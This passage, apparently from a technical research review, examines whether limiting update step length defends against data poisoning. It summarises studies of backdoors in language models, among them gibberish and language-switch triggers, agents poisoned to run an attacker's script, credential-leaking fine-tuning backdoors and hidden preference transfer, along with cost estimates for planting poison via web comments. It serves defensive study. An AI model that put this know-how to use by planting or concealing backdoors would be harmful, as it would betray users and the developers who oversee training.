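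Clipping did not stop the model from learning an association after 15 exposures, and the noise that did stop it would have blocked a correct fact just as well. The test used an invented capital city rather than a backdoor, and the thresholds would be different for a model trained with much larger batches.

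## Poison that does not depend on large gradients

Clipping and implicit updates both limit the length of a step. This helps when harmful examples have unusually large gradients or sharply curved losses, but many poisoning attacks work without either. Each poisoned example looks ordinary on its own, and the harm comes from many small steps in the same direction.

### Direction and agreement

In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes training images too slightly for people to notice and leaves their labels correct. One method, feature collision, which Hong and colleagues used in their single-poison tests, alters a training image so that the network represents it much like the target image. A model that learns to label an altered image of a frog "frog" will tend to label a target image of an aeroplane "frog" too.

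In gradient matching, the attacker computes the gradient gₜ that the target image would produce if it carried the attacker's wrong label. The attacker then adjusts many other images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as gₜ. Ordinary training on these poisons moves the parameters much as a step on the mislabelled target would, teaching the model the wrong label for the target.

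For a short step on a poison with gradient g,

change in the target's loss ≈ −γ × (shrinkage factor) × ‖g‖ × ‖gₜ‖ × cos φ

where the target's loss is the loss with the attacker's label, and φ is the angle between the two gradients. An implicit update lowers the shrinkage factor. It leaves φ unchanged in linear-type models, and nearly unchanged in any model whose loss curves about equally in all the directions that make up the gradient.

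Poisons can align well with gₜ as a group even when each one aligns poorly. Suppose an attacker has 500 poisons, which is 1% of CIFAR-10, and each has a gradient of length 1 with a component of only 0.1 along gₜ and the rest in a random direction. Each gradient is then about 84° away from gₜ. But the 500 gradients add up to 50 along gₜ and only about 22 in all other directions combined, so their sum is about 24° away from gₜ, and halving every step doesn't change that angle.

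A poison with the same gradient length and curvature as a clean example also gets the same shrinkage, so a trainer who makes up the lost ground with a higher learning rate speeds up the poison too. (These calculations are derivations, not published findings.)

The gradient matching attack succeeded in 79% of trials on aeroplane images when Xu and colleagues tested it. Their attacker knew the clean data, the network's architecture and the training method. They note that attacks do much worse when the attacker has to craft the poison on a substitute model.

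A similar attack works on language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave one model a hidden instruction to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer everyday prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed detectable warmth towards it. The remaining answers were bland, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Other models fine-tuned on them still tended to name the chosen subject as their favourite.

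The attack survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including one that paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained to sort answers into five classes, clean or poisoned for one of four subjects, was right about 30% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. The experiments did not measure gradients, but it would be surprising if a limit on step length could separate out poisoned answers that a classifier trained for the task can barely detect.

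### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the best evidence on how many poisoned documents a pre-training attack needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

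Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers counted it as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest models', which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The attack still worked about equally well on both.

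In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from halfway through its original run. The number of poisons again mattered far more than their share of the data. But when each batch contained more poisons, the model had to be trained on more of them in total. The researchers suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, though they have not tested this directly.

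The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results cover simple goals and models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. The study did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

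The gibberish attack is also a poor example of inconspicuous poison, because no model can predict random tokens, so its loss on them stays high even after it has learned the backdoor. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the average loss can't fall below about 12 per token, compared with perhaps 2 or 3 for ordinary text. A filter on loss would probably catch these documents, along with a lot of harmless junk text.

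Gradient length would reveal less. For the usual language-model loss, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores never exceeds √2 for one token, however unlikely that token was. A token that the model gave a 50% chance already produces a gradient of at least 0.5, so a completely unexpected token's gradient at the output is at most about three times as long. The German backdoor should stand out even less, because only the switch to German is surprising and the text that follows is ordinary.

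### Other goals and later stages of training

Some harder attack goals take many more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison taught them to download and run an attacker's script whenever a request contained a file path that included the word "anthropic". Such paths can occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker doesn't have to plant a trigger later.

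The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact. Transcripts of an agent obeying the rule worked much less well. Fluent prose is also less likely than random tokens to produce large gradients, although Hu and colleagues did not measure them. The attack worked even though they capped the length of the whole batch's gradient at the usual 1.0.

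With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and 50.9% of the time on a single attempt. This was after further clean training through fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The success rate over 32 attempts was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest.

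With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five settings that Hu and colleagues tried. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, the figure was 0.8% for the largest model and 20.8% for the middle-sized one, which had trained on less clean text. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the figures don't establish how many documents this attack needs, but they do show that 250 is not always enough.

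Poison that shifts a model's opinions seems to last less well. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) used short texts that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At 0.1% of training tokens, the poison raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

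In the agent study, by contrast, larger models retained the backdoor better. The two experiments differ in their goals, model sizes and fine-tuning data, so the reason isn't clear. Perhaps fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general but rarely affects its response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data.

Poison can also enter during fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to send out the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the training loss did not show whether the backdoor had installed. Four runs that differed only in their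 random seed ended with almost identical losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

In these runs, the backdoor usually stayed inactive without its trigger when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated on ordinary requests, which would make them easy to notice.

Phantom Transfer is an exception to the rule that the number of poisoned examples matters most. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so success followed the percentage. This is probably because their main attack has no trigger, so every clean example teaches the model something about how to answer in general and weakens the poison's effect.

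### What a limit on each document would change

Suppose that a trainer applies the implicit update to each document separately, and that this shrinks the steps on poisoned documents but not on clean ones, an assumption that favours the defence. If the poisoned documents' steps all point in the same direction and add up, halving each step means the attacker needs twice as many poisoned documents for the same effect.

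Graf and colleagues calculated that a comment posted on a randomly chosen web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set, because most pages don't accept comments and filters remove many of the rest. The table combines this figure with the 250 documents used in the gibberish attack to estimate what the attack would require.

| Shrinkage factor on poisoned documents | Documents needed | Share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens | Web pages to try |
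|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shrinkage) | 250 | 0.00016% | 190,000 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.0003% | 380,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.0016% | 1.9 million |
| 0.01 | 25,000 | 0.016% | 19 million |

These rough calculations make the attack look easier than it is in one respect, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. But even in the last row, the poison is a tiny share of the data. An attacker who can automate posting might easily reach the second or third row.

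The lower rows also require curvature that fluent text may not have. When explicit steps on a document would be stable, the shrinkage factor stays above one third, so the attacker would need at most 750 documents instead of 250.

If Souly and colleagues are right that the number of successive steps on poison matters, limiting step length looks like an even weaker defence. Their attack works best when the poison is spread over many batches and makes up only a small part of each step, which is already the situation a step limit is meant to create.

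A modest reduction could still defeat an attacker with a fixed supply of poison. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, 1,000 examples often installed the backdoor, but fewer than 750 never did. If halving each step had the same effect as halving the number of examples, an attacker with 1,000 would in effect have only 500, too few to install the backdoor. The tests of private fine-tuning on film reviews showed a similar pattern, with strong protection against 67 poisoned examples and almost none against 3,367.

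### Cloned poisons and curvature

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) derives a formula for the combined effect of many near-identical poisoned examples in kernel ridge regression, which Granziol uses as an exact description of very wide neural networks. The model's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples, as measured by a function called a kernel. A penalty keeps the weights small.

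Suppose m poisons are almost copies of one input and all have the label y. Write k for the similarity of that input to itself, and c for the strength of the penalty times the number of training examples. Ridge regression gives each example a weight equal to its remaining error divided by c. If the prediction at the poisoned input comes almost entirely from the poisons, it equals k times their total weight W, so

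W = m(y − kW)/c, which gives W = y × m/(c + km)

The effect on an input with the trigger is W times that input's similarity to the poison, so the effect is proportional to m/(c + km). While m is small, each clone adds about as much as the last. Once km is much larger than c, more clones add almost nothing.

Granziol then asks whether such an attack leaves visible traces in the curvature with respect to inputs. This describes how fast the loss's gradient changes as somebody alters the image, with the model held fixed. It is a different quantity from the curvature in the implicit update, which describes how the loss changes as the parameters move. For the exponential kernel, where similarity falls off with distance over a typical width, the main part of the input curvature at the triggered input is

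(distance to the poison)² / width⁴ × (effect of the poison)²

The table uses c = 100, k = 1, a label of 1 and a width of 1.

| Clones, m | m/(c + km) | Input curvature at distance 0.1 | Input curvature at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.00008 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0082 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0097 | 0.36 |

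At a distance of 0.1, the triggered input is nearly a copy of the poison, so the poison has almost its full effect. Yet the input curvature is about 37 times lower than at a distance of 1, where the poison has only 61% of its full effect. A defender who looks for peaks in input curvature would miss the more effective attack if clean data produced larger peaks.

An implicit step in linear regression on the summed loss of m clones removes a share mk/(1/γ + mk) of their error, where k is now the squared length of the input. Apart from the factor k, this is the formula above with 1/γ in place of c. Halving the learning rate γ therefore doubles the number of clones needed for a given effect, just as doubling the ridge penalty does. Neither change lowers the limit on what the attacker can achieve with enough clones.

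For the exponential kernel, shrinkage can't separate poison from clean data. The curvature of an example's squared loss with respect to the parameters equals the similarity of the input to itself, which is 1 for every input. An implicit step on any single example therefore has the same shrinkage factor, 1/(1 + γ). This result and the comparison with implicit steps are derived from Granziol's model and are not results in the paper.

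The model assumes squared loss, a tight cluster of poisons and little interference from clean data near the trigger. To see how much carries over to real networks, Granziol trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with a small L-shaped trigger on up to 3% of the images. For each class other than the attacker's, the average triggered image was only 20% to 30% as far from the attacker's class as the average untriggered image, measured in the network's last layer before the output. This supports the idea that poisons act as near-copies, at least in the network's internal representation.

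As the share of poison rose, the attack began to work before the mark became visible in the strongest direction of input curvature. The mark appeared with more poison, so a strong attack can be detected this way. A second trigger, a slight image warp that people could hardly see, left a visible grid pattern even at 0.1% poison.

Granziol also tested a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the input, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in an image. With 2% poison, random crops and flips of the images, and the strongest of three penalties, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time after 90 epochs, and accuracy was 75.2%. After 450 epochs, accuracy had risen to 79.1% and attack success to 70.7%. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its combined defence produced the first networks known to be immune to data poisoning. The penalty seems partly to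 have delayed the attack, much as shorter steps delay learning from an example that is visited repeatedly.

### Poisons that stand out and attacks that fail

Some poisons do have unusual gradients, as Hong and colleagues found with images of clothing. In regression, attackers who want the most damage from each poison tend to choose extreme values. The SEVER defence exploits this by removing examples whose gradients are extreme in the directions of greatest variation.

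An attacker can avoid such checks by accepting less damage per example. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed attacks that balance damage against the risk of detection. These attacks use more poisoned examples with smaller changes, and they got past existing defences even though the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. In some tests, the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that adding the extra examples may take little effort if the data come from many identical sensors that share a security flaw.

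Their own defence rejects points based on how uncertain the model is about its predictions for them. It outperformed earlier defences against stealthy attacks that used many poisoned examples. Limiting step length also gives attackers a reason to replace a few extreme examples with many moderate ones, so testing the limit only against extreme examples would overstate its value.

Many attacks fail even without a defence. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. For images that the models often misclassified, gradient matching succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For images that they reliably classified correctly, average success was as low as 47.28%, depending on the attacker's intended class.

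They also calculate, for each set of parameters an attacker might target, a minimum share of poison below which training cannot settle there. This minimum depends on how strongly the clean data pull training away from those parameters, not on step size. Some targets are therefore hard to reach under any update rule. If a target needs only a small shift in the parameters, the attacker may still reach it when the steps are shortened.

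Results for language models vary just as much. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked nearly every time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. That model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports at least 99% success with 100 poisons in some scenarios, and less than 8% in others with twice that share of poison. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a backdoor meant to make coding agents leak a configuration file worked outside the kind of task in its training data only when poison exceeded 10% of that data.

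These failures are encouraging, but they make defences harder to judge. An implicit update could appear to stop an attack that would have failed anyway. It could also fail against one that happened to suit the model. A fair test would need several goals, several random seeds and an undefended model trained on the same poison each time.

### Rare but correct examples

A correct example can also produce a long step if it contains something the model has rarely seen. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses the resulting trade-off for a cap on each example's contribution to a regression. A low cap discards information from rare clean examples, while a high cap gives the poison more influence.

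Suppose the share of clean examples whose contribution exceeds u is 1/u². Capping contributions at τ then lowers the clean average by 1/τ. If a share ε of the data is poison, it can shift the average by about ετ. With 0.01% poison, a cap of 10 gives an error of 0.1 from capping clean examples and 0.001 from poison. With a cap of 1,000, the errors are 0.001 from capping and 0.1 from poison. The best cap is 100, where each error is 0.01.

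At that cap, 1/100², or 0.01%, of clean examples lose part of their contribution, which equals the share of poison. The two shares are also equal if 1/u² is replaced by 1/u^q for any q above 1. Under these assumptions, even a trainer who chooses the best cap cuts back one clean example for every poisoned one. These results follow from the theory by simple algebra and do not appear in the paper.

Rare information also changes how quickly the harm shrinks as the amount of poison falls. Halder and colleagues show that in a smooth problem without heavy tails, the extra error is generally proportional to ε², so a hundredfold cut in poison reduces it 10,000-fold. With the 1/u² tail and the best cap, the same cut reduces the error only a hundredfold when data is plentiful, and only tenfold when the model has about as many parameters as examples. The theory covers general performance, not backdoors,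 and the researchers did not test such a cap in a language model.

An implicit update lets the model learn more from rare examples than clipping at a fixed cap does. On the large but correct input in the one-parameter model (x = 10, y = 30), one implicit step covers 91% of the distance to the right answer, while a clipped step covers 10%. A poisoned example with the same curvature also covers 91% of the distance to its target, so it can bring the model close to the attacker's label in one step.

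Text in less common languages probably produces high losses and long steps when training a language model, so a strict cap could slow learning most in those languages. Graf and colleagues suggest that poison may also be easier to spread in them, because an attacker needs less of it to make up a large share of the available text. If so, loosening the cap to help the model learn these languages would also weaken the defence where poison is easiest to plant.
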